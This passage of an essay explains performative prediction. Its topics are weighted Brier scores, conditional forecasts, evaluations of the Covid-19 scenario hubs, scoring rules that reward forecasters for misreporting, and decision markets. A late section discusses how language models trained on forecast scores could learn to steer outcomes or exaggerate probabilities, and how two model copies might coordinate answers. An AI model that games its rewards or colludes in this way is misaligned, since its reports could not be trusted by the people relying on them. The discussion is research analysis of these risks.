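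The ordinary Brier score does not account for this. Over all 100 pupils, the forecast of 40% scores 0.208, while a forecast of 24% would have scored better, at 0.182. A school that chose its model by this score would replace a correct warning with a lower forecast, and might then decide that the pupils hardly needed help.

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) uses a model of pneumonia deaths in Pittsburgh as a case study. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatic patients home, and more of those patients would have died.

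Zezulka and Genin conclude that a model guiding such decisions should predict counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same person under each available action. For the school, that means predicting a 40% risk without support and 20% with it. They also point out that some errors are easier to notice than others. Doctors would have seen that supposedly low-risk asthmatics were dying. But if an employment office denies training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and they stay unemployed, the office may take this as proof that the forecast was right.

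### Weighting the pupils who went without support

The school can recover the right answer by scoring only the unsupported pupils and giving each of them extra weight. Let pᵢ be the forecast for pupil i, let yᵢ be 1 if the pupil drops out and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be the probability that the pupil goes unsupported. Then

Weighted Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² / eᵢ,

where the sum covers only the unsupported pupils but n counts all of them. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, derive this formula for treatments in general. Statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting.

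With a forecast of 40%, the squared error is 0.36 for each of the 8 unsupported pupils who dropped out and 0.16 for each of the 12 who stayed, for a total of 4.8. Each pupil had a 20% chance of going unsupported, so dividing by 0.2 gives 24, and dividing by 100 pupils gives 0.24. This is the best expected score possible when the true risk is 40%. A forecast of 24% scores 0.266, so the correct forecast now has the better score.

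In this lottery every pupil had the same chance of support, so a plain average over the 20 unsupported pupils would also have given 0.24. The weights matter when the chances differ. Suppose that half the pupils often miss school, and that without support 60% of these absentees would drop out, against 20% of the others. The average risk is still 40%. Counsellors now pick 40 of the 50 absentees and 10 of the 50 others for support. Of the unsupported pupils, 6 of the 10 absentees and 8 of the 40 others drop out, which is 28% overall, so the forecast again looks too high. Weighting corrects this by dividing the dropouts in each group by that group's chance of going unsupported. The 6 absentees count as 6/0.2 = 30 dropouts and the 8 others as 8/0.8 = 10, which makes 40 in 100.

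Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, call the unweighted shortcut the "subset approach" and warn that it suffers from selection bias. They extend the weighting to treatments that people can start at any time. An evaluator follows each untreated patient until treatment begins, then drops that patient from the count and gives more weight to similar patients who are still untreated. Keogh and van Geloven try the method on forecasts used in allocating donor livers. They also cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions under a stated treatment, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

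The weighted score assumes that the records include everything that affects both who gets support and who drops out, which the data can't fully confirm. If counsellors favour pupils who seem unhappy, and nobody records that, the unsupported pupils will be happier than the weights allow for, and a correct forecast will look too high. The main advantage of assigning support by lottery is that it avoids this problem.

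The outcomes of unsupported pupils must also be what they would have been if nobody had received support. They won't be if supported pupils persuade their friends to stay in school, or if teachers quietly help the pupils who lost the lottery. Every kind of pupil must also have some chance of going unsupported, or the formula divides by zero.

Without a lottery, the evaluator also has to estimate each pupil's chance of going unsupported, and a bad estimate gives a bad score. Boyer and colleagues reduce this risk by combining the weights with a separate model of how large the forecast's errors tend to be for each kind of pupil. The combined estimate approaches the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the error model is correct. The forecasting model itself can be badly wrong without invalidating the evaluation.

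Weighting can't make up for a small sample. Each unsupported pupil in the lottery stands for five pupils, and with only 20 of them, luck could easily move the observed dropout rate by 10 points. The problem is worse when the forecast is for people who follow a course of treatment for years, because few may do so. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) therefore suggests also repeating the validation with the assumed effect of treatment set 10% or 20% larger or smaller.

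### When the forecast alone decides who gets help

Now suppose the school drops the lottery and supports every pupil whose forecast is 30% or more. All 100 pupils with a 40% forecast get support, and 20 drop out. Their risk may have been 40% and the support halved it, or it may have been only 20% and the support did nothing. The records fit both explanations equally well, and records from another thousand pupils under the same rule would not help. The school's unsupported pupils all have forecasts below 30%, so their outcomes can't show what would have happened to pupils at 40% without support.

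Many institutions would naturally adopt this rule, and the more faithfully they follow their model, the less they can learn about it. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant below a cut-off never sees whether those applicants would have repaid.

A change in the treatment threshold restores some of the evidence. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) considers a patient with a 12% predicted risk, who gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing such patients before and after the change shows the treatment's effect, provided nothing else changed and doctors don't adjust the inputs to get the treatment they want. But the comparison provides little evidence about patients far from either threshold, such as those with a 40% risk.

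A lottery is better where it is feasible. The school could afford only 80 places, so 20 pupils would have gone without support under any rule. The objection that it is unfair to deny help at random is stronger when there is enough help for everyone.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by making a separate forecast for each action people might take. Boeken and colleagues apply this to the government whose response made any single forecast of a Covid-19 outbreak wrong. Suppose the forecaster instead says that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The government orders distancing because it has the lower forecast risk, and no outbreak follows. Both forecasts were correct, though only the one for distancing was tested.

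The same problem can arise when outcomes are uncertain. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) gives an example in which the risk is 80% without intervention and 25% with it, and the authorities again intervene if the forecast exceeds 50%. No single forecast is correct in this example either, but the pair of forecasts, one for each case, is correct whatever the authorities do.

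A conditional forecast works here because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision, so it has no further effect once the decision is given. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the stated conditions and no hidden factor drives both the conditions and the outcome. If the forecast can also influence the outcome in some other way, a correct one is not guaranteed, because one can construct a case in which every conditional forecast is wrong.

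For example, a frightening forecast may keep people at home even if the government orders nothing, so the risk "without distancing orders" would again depend on the forecast. The forecaster could add people's voluntary behaviour to the conditions, but then someone has to measure it. Hidden factors are also common. A government that orders distancing despite a mild forecast has probably seen alarming hospital reports, so outbreaks under distancing would be more frequent after mild forecasts than after severe ones. Boeken and colleagues concede that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

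A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every condition that has some chance of occurring once the forecast is published, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that then have no chance of occurring. Suppose a forecast gives an event an 80% chance without intervention and a 25% chance with it, and the authorities always intervene after hearing this. Experience can then confirm the 25% but not the 80%. A forecaster who had said 60% or 99% instead of 80% would have the same record, though the exaggeration might have persuaded the authorities to accept a costly intervention. The untested half of the forecast is often what motivated the decision. This also complicates paying forecasters for accuracy, since the payment can depend only on conditions that occur.

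Even so, a conditional forecast is more useful to people who have to choose what to do. *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, by Genin and Zezulka, contrasts two employment services that predict long-term unemployment. Belgium's gives priority to people at high risk, while Austria's planned to concentrate support on the middle group for efficiency. A single risk score can't settle this dispute because it doesn't show whom training helps. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, though they stood to gain the most from them. Advocates of efficiency and advocates of helping the worst-off could therefore have supported the same policy.

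### Scoring pandemic scenarios

Epidemiologists made conditional forecasts on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic, usually calling them scenario projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to score them. The hub brought together independent modelling teams and released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks under each of four scenarios. The scenarios typically combined two uncertain conditions, each set at two levels, such as low or high vaccine uptake and a less or more transmissible variant. The hub then merged the teams' projections into an ensemble.

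A projection can miss because the scenario was unrealistic or because the models were bad. The evaluation by Howerton and colleagues tries to separate these causes, starting with the scenarios. They had data to assess 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions, and in 14 of those 19 the true value mostly fell between the two assumed levels. New variants did the most to make the scenarios unrealistic. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period.

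They then judged the models on what they call plausible scenario-weeks. They excluded every week after an unanticipated variant had exceeded half of national infections, which removed 20% of projection weeks. In the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened with vaccination and variants, which left 31% of all scenario-weeks. Most of the projections were bound to go unscored because each round had four scenarios and only one actual outcome.

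The ensemble was overconfident even in the weeks it was judged on. Its 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases only 79% of the time, and those of the typical individual model did so about 40% of the time. Howerton and colleagues also used the weighted interval score, which penalises intervals both for missing the outcome and for being wide. By this measure, the ensemble's error was 46% lower for cases and 58% lower for deaths than that of a naive model that assumed no change. Its error for cases was 48% higher than that of forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use much more recent data. The ensemble correctly projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising.

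This separation makes it possible to identify who or what was at fault. The hub's sixth round missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although the true values for Delta's transmissibility and for vaccination fell within the ranges it had assumed. Those assumptions therefore can't explain the error. Howerton and colleagues think the likely causes included vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and changes in people's behaviour.

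The separation is imperfect. If the models were sound and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, the plausible scenario-weeks should have had the best scores. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were apparently right for the wrong reasons. The evaluators, who included members of the hub, also chose the plausible scenarios after the fact, which they acknowledge may have biased the results in the hub's favour. They suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred, which would be a cleaner test.

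The evaluation doesn't test the difference between scenarios, which is often what a government wants to know. Two rounds informed the American decision in September 2022 to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages. Evaluators can compare the booster scenario with what followed, but they can't check the other scenario because they can't observe what would have happened without the recommendation.

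In England, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, judged their own team's projections, which had informed the lifting of the lockdown, more loosely. They argued that no projection can allow for unknowable factors such as new variants, so they asked whether the projections had been close enough to be useful instead of doing a rigorous statistical comparison. Hospital admissions up to September 2021 generally fell within the projections' 95% intervals. But the first set of projections had left out the Delta variant and assumed too fast a vaccine rollout, which made the epidemic look too mild. It had also underestimated vaccine protection and people's caution, which made the epidemic look too severe, so the errors partly cancelled out. Keeling and colleagues deserve credit for listing these errors, because a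 reader who saw only the match with hospital admissions would have trusted the model too much.

### "My warning prevented it"

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say, sometimes correctly, that the warning prevented it. England planned to lift its last legal limits on social contact on 21 June 2021. According to *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, modellers that month projected a large third wave of infections, hospital admissions and deaths if the plan went ahead. They projected that waiting a month would dampen the wave substantially but not stop the epidemic's growth. The government waited until 19 July, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had lifted the limits in June.

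To support the defence, a forecaster should show that the warning changed what people did. In England, the government postponed a published date after receiving projections, though it had other advice too. The forecaster also needs evidence that the action works, preferably evidence that compares those who took it with similar people or places that did not. England's case is weaker on this point, because Keeling and colleagues infer that concern about Delta made people more cautious in June 2021, so some of the wave might have been avoided without the delay.

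The effect also has to be large enough to explain the error. In the school, the forecast was 16 points above the overall dropout rate. The lottery shows that support lowered the risk by 20 points, and 80% of pupils received it, so support accounts for all 16 points (0.8 × 20) and the defence succeeds completely. If support had lowered the risk by only 5 points, it would have accounted for 4 of the 16, and the forecaster would have been responsible for the other 12.

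Without such evidence, a forecaster who simply warns of an outbreak can claim to have been right if it comes and to have prevented it if it doesn't. Stating in advance how the risk depends on people's response prevents this. Suppose an agency tells 40 similar towns that the risk of an outbreak is 80% without distancing and 25% with it, and half of them order distancing. The agency is then predicting about 16 outbreaks in the 20 towns that do nothing and about 5 in the others. If only 8 of the towns that did nothing have outbreaks, it can't credit distancing orders for the shortfall, because those towns had none. If 12 of the towns that ordered distancing have outbreaks, its forecast for those towns was wrong too.

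The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this practice for disasters of all kinds. A climate scientist, for example, could warn of what will happen if nobody responds and separately predict what will happen given the likely response. The essay also cites Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much societies adapt to a threat. A forecaster with this bias would keep predicting disasters that don't happen, and might sincerely believe each time that the warning had prevented the disaster. The essay suggests that some disagreement about the risks of advanced AI also comes from forecasters making different unstated assumptions about how companies and governments will respond.

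Conditions stated in advance help only if outsiders can check whether they were met. The hub's early scenarios specified how well people would comply with measures such as distancing, but Howerton and colleagues found no data precise enough to tell which scenario had come closest. A forecaster could exploit this by choosing conditions that nobody measures. Forecasters can also use unforeseen events as an excuse. It was reasonable to excuse the hub from forecasting variants that nobody had yet identified, but the evaluators chose the cut-off of half of infections only when they did the scoring. It would be better to agree beforehand on which events void a forecast. The same applies to central banks, whose inflation forecasts often assume a particular path for interest rates.

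### Short horizons

Some users, such as a hospital planning next week's staffing, need to know what will happen whatever the authorities decide, and can't do much with four scenarios. Forecasters can help them by predicting only a short way ahead, which leaves little time for people's reactions to affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention a project in Germany and Poland that forecast Covid-19 over brief horizons for this reason. The approach suits epidemics because infections take time to show up in the figures. Most of the people who will die of Covid-19 next week already have it, and a lockdown announced today won't change that. Evaluators can compare these short-range forecasts with the outcome in the ordinary way.

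The remedy is partial because the most important decisions often need more notice. The American hub took five weeks on average to go from defining its scenarios to releasing its projections, and a vaccination campaign takes months. A short horizon also does not guarantee accuracy. The separate American hub that forecast one to four weeks ahead flagged its own four-week forecasts of cases and hospital admissions as unreliable.

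Whether a forecast's horizon is short depends on how quickly people react to the forecast. A week is short for deaths in an epidemic but long for a bank, as the run on IndyMac showed. On a video site, no horizon is short enough to exclude the forecast's influence, because the forecast takes effect before the visitor can click.

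## Scoring rules when the forecaster can move the outcome

If a forecaster's pay depends on a score, or a developer trains a model on one, the score influences the forecasts. Even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonesty if the forecast affects the outcome.

If an event has probability 0.3 + 0.5p once a forecaster has published p, the fixed point is 60%, and a forecaster who publishes it has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead announces that the event is certain, its probability rises to 80%. The forecast is now 20 points too high, but an 80% event is easier to predict than a 60% one, and the expected score improves to 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. The expected score for this event simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the forecaster gains by overstating the probability, all the way up to 100%.

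A self-defeating forecast also gives a reason to misreport, though a weaker one in this example. If the event's probability is 0.9 − 0.5p, the fixed point is again 60%, with a score of 0.24. The expected score is 2p² − 2.3p + 0.9, which is lowest at a forecast of 57.5%. At that forecast, the event has a probability of 61.25% and the score is 0.23875. The forecaster understates the risk because a lower forecast makes the event likelier and so slightly more predictable. But lowering the forecast also widens the gap between it and the event's probability, and the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain in predictability.

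### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues study strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. They prove that when the forecast does influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a probability that is correct once it has been reported. The result assumes that the outcome's probability depends on the report through a randomly drawn smooth function, and it excludes reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

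Under the Brier score, a forecaster who moves a small distance d away from the fixed point loses accuracy in proportion to d². The move also shifts the event's probability by d times the slope of the response function, which changes the event's predictability in proportion to d. For a small enough d, the gain from steering towards a more predictable outcome is therefore larger than the loss of accuracy. The exceptions are a slope of zero, where the forecast has no influence, and a fixed point at exactly 50%, where a small push in either direction barely changes predictability.

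The same reasoning gives the size of the error. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

p − R(p) = slope × (p − 0.5).

In the self-defeating example, the formula gives −0.5 × 0.075 = −0.0375, an understatement of 3.75 points. When the best report is 0% or 100%, the formula gives an upper limit on the error. In the first example, the limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20.

For scoring rules in general, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error by the slope of the response function multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the event's probability changes, which is the reward for steering the outcome. The denominator is the curvature of that expected score, which determines the penalty for a misreport. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error can't exceed half the steepest slope. An auditor who knows that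 at most a tenth of any change in the forecast passes through to the outcome can therefore rule out a profitable misreport of more than 5 percentage points, without knowing anything else about the response function.

Weak influence can still produce noticeable errors. In simulations with straight-line response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst error reaches the bound for every slope up to 0.5. With a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 87.5%, for example, the best report is 100% and the event's true probability is 90%. At a slope of 0.5, the worst error is 25 points. It shrinks at steeper slopes because the true probability then stays closer to the forecast, even when the forecast is exaggerated.

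They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and their software solved 948 of them in the time allowed. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, averaged 0.10. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7 would produce roughly that distance. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the forecaster's influence did. Large errors are therefore possible, but nobody knows how closely these random functions resemble the responses of real depositors or borrowers, so we can't infer from the simulations how often a real forecaster would have a reason to make such errors.

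### A scoring rule that nearly works

For an event with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes. The rule must punish misreports heavily compared with the reward it gives for steering, and it must do so at every probability. An exponential function has this property. Let the outcome y be 1 or 0, and pay the forecaster

e^(Kp) × [1 + K(y − p)],

where a higher payment is better and K is a large number. When the forecast has no influence, honesty is the best policy, as with the Brier score. When it has influence, the error at the best report is only the slope divided by K. With K at 50, the best report in the first example is 62%, and the event then has a probability of 61%.

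The drawback is that the rule penalises misreporting very unevenly. With K at 50, the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is a half. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near a half, and that an AI model trained on such a rule might be bad at predicting events with even odds. They also prove that any rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, even if the comparison covers only probabilities between a quarter and three-quarters. The imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

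The exponential rule also gives the highest fixed point the best score. In the earlier bank-run example, the newspaper would score better by forecasting 90% than 10%. Swapping "run" and "no run" in the formula would make 10% score better, so the choice of formula influences whether the bank suffers a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness. They also prove that when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the slope of the response function. A rule could still do well for one particular response function, but its designer would have to know that function in advance.

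### Forecasters who ignore their own influence

The forecasters described so far know how people will respond to a forecast and take advantage of it. A forecaster who treats the outcome's probability as unaffected by the forecast has no reason to try to steer the outcome. In the first example, such a forecaster who starts at 100% and keeps correcting the forecast to match the observed frequency will publish 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and approach 60%.

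This is the repeated retraining described earlier, and Oesterheld and colleagues find the same tendency in other kinds of learning. One is no-regret learning, in which a forecaster tries to do almost as well as the best alternative forecasts would have done on the outcomes that actually occurred. The comparison leaves out the different outcomes those alternatives would have caused. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the long run such a forecaster has low average regret if and only if its forecasts are close to the probabilities that result from making them.

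A prediction market can reach the same point without anyone intending it. Traders trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. In the first example, the event has a 55% chance when the price is 50 cents, so a buyer can expect to make 5 cents on each contract. Buying pushes the price up until it reaches 60 cents, where the profit disappears. A small trader barely moves the price, and so gains nothing by considering how a trade affects the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the market settles near a fixed point if each trader has little weight. A trader who already owns many contracts might consider that effect, because buying more would make the event more likely and all of those contracts more valuable.

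A forecaster who ignores their own influence has no incentive to misreport, but can still reach a harmful fixed point. The newspaper that revises its forecasts in good faith still ends at 10% or 90%, depending on where it started.

### Forecasts for a decision

A conditional forecast for each possible action need not depend on which action people take. But when a decision-maker acts on these forecasts, the forecaster gains a new way to influence the outcome. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. In business terms, a company wants to pick the project most likely to make a profit, and its expert knows that project A has a 50% chance and project B a 25% chance. If the expert reports these chances, the company picks A, and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the expert instead gives A a 20% chance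 and B its true 25%, the company picks B and never tests the false forecast for A. The expert's expected score then improves to 0.1875.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if a single expert advises a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision-maker chooses the best action.

Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run one prediction market for each possible action and cancel the bets on actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. In its example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market puts the chance of profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader knows that solar's real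 chance is one-third and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader collects the reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Making some decisions at random

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing the score by the probability of the action the decision-maker takes. This is the weighting used earlier for pupils who went without support. Suppose the company picks the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Each forecast then counts in full on average, whichever project looks better. An honest expert has an expected total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and lying about A raises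 it by 0.09.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. They have no reason to neglect any question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

To get this honesty, the company must sometimes take a project that it believes to be worse. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market must give every action a non-zero chance of being chosen, including the worst one. The company can reduce the chance of choosing B from 10% to 1%, but then it must multiply the score for B by 100. If an honest expert gives B a 25% chance of making a profit, and B is chosen and does make one, the penalty is 56.25 instead of 0.5625 before scaling. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision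 Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities also expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses.

Choosing at random is reasonable when every option is tolerable, as when a school allocates scarce places by lottery. It is much harder to defend when one option is catastrophic. A government could hardly promise to let an epidemic spread one time in a hundred to keep its forecasters honest, and the forecasters might not believe such a promise.

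### Paying the expert in shares

A company can also avoid the problem by giving the expert a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Suppose the expert receives a share that pays $1 if the chosen project makes a profit. The share is worth 50 cents under project A and 25 cents under project B, so the expert recommends A. The company can then offer more shares at a range of prices. If the expert buys every share priced below 50 cents and none above, this reveals that A's chance of profit is 50%.

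That is all the company needs if the only outcomes are profit and loss. With more outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this approach can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action and its average value to the decision-maker. It can't also reward an accurate forecast of, say, the risk of bankruptcy, because any such reward would tempt the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. In their example, the best action leads to several equally likely outcomes and another leads to a bad outcome for certain. With four equally likely outcomes, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better gives an honest expert 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the action that is certain to end badly.

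Boeken and colleagues show that the company can add a reward for accuracy if it knows that the best action is better than every other by some minimum margin. The reward must be too small to make up for that margin. In the example, recommending B costs the expert 25 cents a share, so an accuracy bonus of at most 20 cents gives the expert no reason to recommend it. The company has to know the margin before it hears the forecasts. It may know this for a risky operation or a bold advertising campaign, but not for most decisions.

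When there are several experts, none of them should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give advice that leads to it. Hudson raises a more basic objection, that the decision-maker must first put a number on every outcome. A company can use its profits, but a health ministry would have to agree on the value of a death prevented and of a month of schooling lost. An expert paid by such a formula would also gain from anything the formula omits or misvalues.

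### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters predict the result of every action and giving each one its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If one forecaster steers a company towards an easily predicted project, its rivals' scores improve too, so it gains no advantage.

Suppose two experts advise the company, which considers only the more favourable of their forecasts for each project. If both report honestly, the company takes A and both receive zero. If one claims that A has a 20% chance, the other's forecast of 50% still leads the company to take A, and the liar does worse than the rival by 0.09. If both tell this lie, the company takes B and both receive zero, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth instead. An expert who overstates a bad project, say by giving B an 80% chance, leads the company to take it but then does worse than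 any rival who gave the right figure.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its preferred action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike must be of this zero-sum kind. The protection against errors is much weaker in forecasts for the actions not taken, where a rival can exploit a gross error but small errors may survive. The company can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among them at random. Unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, it can leave out actions it would never accept.

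The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Without that assumption, an expert with private knowledge can have a reason to steer the company towards the subject of that knowledge. Suppose both experts know that A has a 30% chance, but only the first knows that B has a 25% chance, while the second puts it at 5%. By claiming 31% for B, the first expert gets the company to choose it. The first expert's forecast is off by 6 points and the second's by 20, so the first expects to win by 0.0364. If the first expert had been honest, the company would have chosen A and the two would have tied at zero.

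Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training let the networks learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition between predictions from the same network improved both accuracy and results, even when the two predictions differed. It also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. These are toy experiments, and two copies of a more capable model might coordinate. If they always gave identical answers, both would score zero whatever they said, so neither would lose points by lying.

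### Scoring only the gap

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert lied only about the project that the company rejected. If decision-makers respond to forecasts in other ways, the expert may also gain by lying about the action they take. Suppose the company will switch from A to a safer project C only if the expert puts C's risk of failure below 5%, and the true risk is 10%. Honesty leads to A and an expected score of 0.25, while understating C's risk as 4% leads to C and a better expected score of 0.0936. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this for every way a decision might depend on the forecasts, unless the rule is useless as an incentive, for instance because it pays everyone the same.

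Their solution is to remove q(1 − q), the part of the expected Brier score that steering can reduce, and to score only (p − q)², the squared difference between the forecast p and the resulting probability q. In the first example of this section, this score is zero for a forecast of 60% and 0.04 for a forecast of 100%, so overstating the probability no longer improves the score.

The evaluator doesn't know q and has to estimate it from several outcomes that followed the same forecast. If the event happened in a share h of n cases, the estimate is

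Gap = (h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for the chance difference between h and q, which would otherwise make even a perfect forecast appear wrong. If a forecaster announces certainty for 20 similar towns and the event happens in 16 of them, the estimated gap is 0.04 − 0.0084 = 0.0316. A single estimate can be too high or too low, and even negative, but it is right on average for any n of at least two. A forecaster who cares only about the expected score therefore does best by giving a correct forecast, if one exists.

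The method can't be used for one-off events such as IndyMac's failure, because it needs many cases with the same forecast. It suits a lender with thousands of applicants better, though like any calibration test it doesn't show whether the forecasts distinguish good borrowers from bad. The score is also the same at every fixed point, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank all count as perfect. This at least removes the incentive to prefer a bank run that the Brier score and the exponential rule both give the forecaster.

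### Language models trained on scores

Developers now use proper scores to train language models to forecast through reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a larger set of generated ones. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, where lower is better. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs of the model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

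More recent systems also learn to look for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, replayed using an archive of dated news. At several dates before each event was settled, the model searched the articles then available and gave probabilities. Training improved its Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are summed over all possible answers, so they are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues. When the trained and untrained models were given the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Better searching improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is also the step at which a forecaster would misreport.

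None of this training allows for influence on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues justify their reward by calling the Brier score strictly proper, and Ye and colleagues' analysis of training explicitly assumes that the model's reports are independent of the outcome. That assumption is safe for archived events, because a forecast made in 2026 can't change what happened in 2025. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *FutureWorld*. Each evening, their system asks a model about events due the next day, such as the high temperature in Dallas, then retrieves the outcomes and updates the model. Its mathematical description still has no term for the forecast's effect on the event. The omission is harmless while the system only stores the forecasts, but if people acted on them before the outcome was known, the same loop could reward the model for steering events.

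Whether it would do so depends on whether the forecasts compared in training share an outcome. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If all the sampled forecasts are scored against the same outcome, a change that makes the outcome more predictable helps the whole group, and most of the advantage cancels out, much as in Hudson's competition. But if each sampled forecast goes to a different customer and affects that customer's outcome, the advantage doesn't cancel, and in the first example training would push the model's forecasts towards 100%.

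However, standard GRPO can produce extreme forecasts even when the forecaster has no influence on outcomes, so they are not proof of steering. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Consider an event with a 10% chance and two sampled forecasts, 0% and 10%. The 0% forecast scores slightly better nine times in ten and much worse the tenth time, so its average score is worse. After the division, the size of the difference no longer matters, and training favours 0% because it scores better more often. When Turtel and colleagues used the standard method without safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues also dropped the division, and found that keeping it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

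Careful training doesn't guarantee how a model will behave in use. Hudson suggests that a model trained only on past events might learn to pursue a good score in general, and then steer outcomes once it can influence them. Choosing between models by their scores could have a similar effect, even if neither model has learned to pursue a good score. Suppose a company tests two models on separate groups of customers, whose outcomes respond to forecasts as in the first example. One model forecasts 60% and is right, while the other forecasts 100% and is wrong by 20 points. The second model gets the better Brier score, so a company that selects on that score will keep it.

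## Testing whether a forecast changed the outcome

Records of forecasts and outcomes can't by themselves show whether a forecast changed the outcome, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it labels "risky", and 30% of them default, compared with 10% of the others. The labels may have been right, or the higher rate may have caused some of the defaults.

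A statistical test would find a large difference between the two groups even if the labels had no influence, because the model is designed to separate likely defaulters from unlikely ones. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics, an auditor can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the characteristics without further assumptions, however many records the model has produced. Each kind of person has received only one forecast, so nobody has seen how such people fare with another. An auditor therefore needs forecasts that vary for some reason unrelated to the people they describe.

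### Assigning forecasts at random

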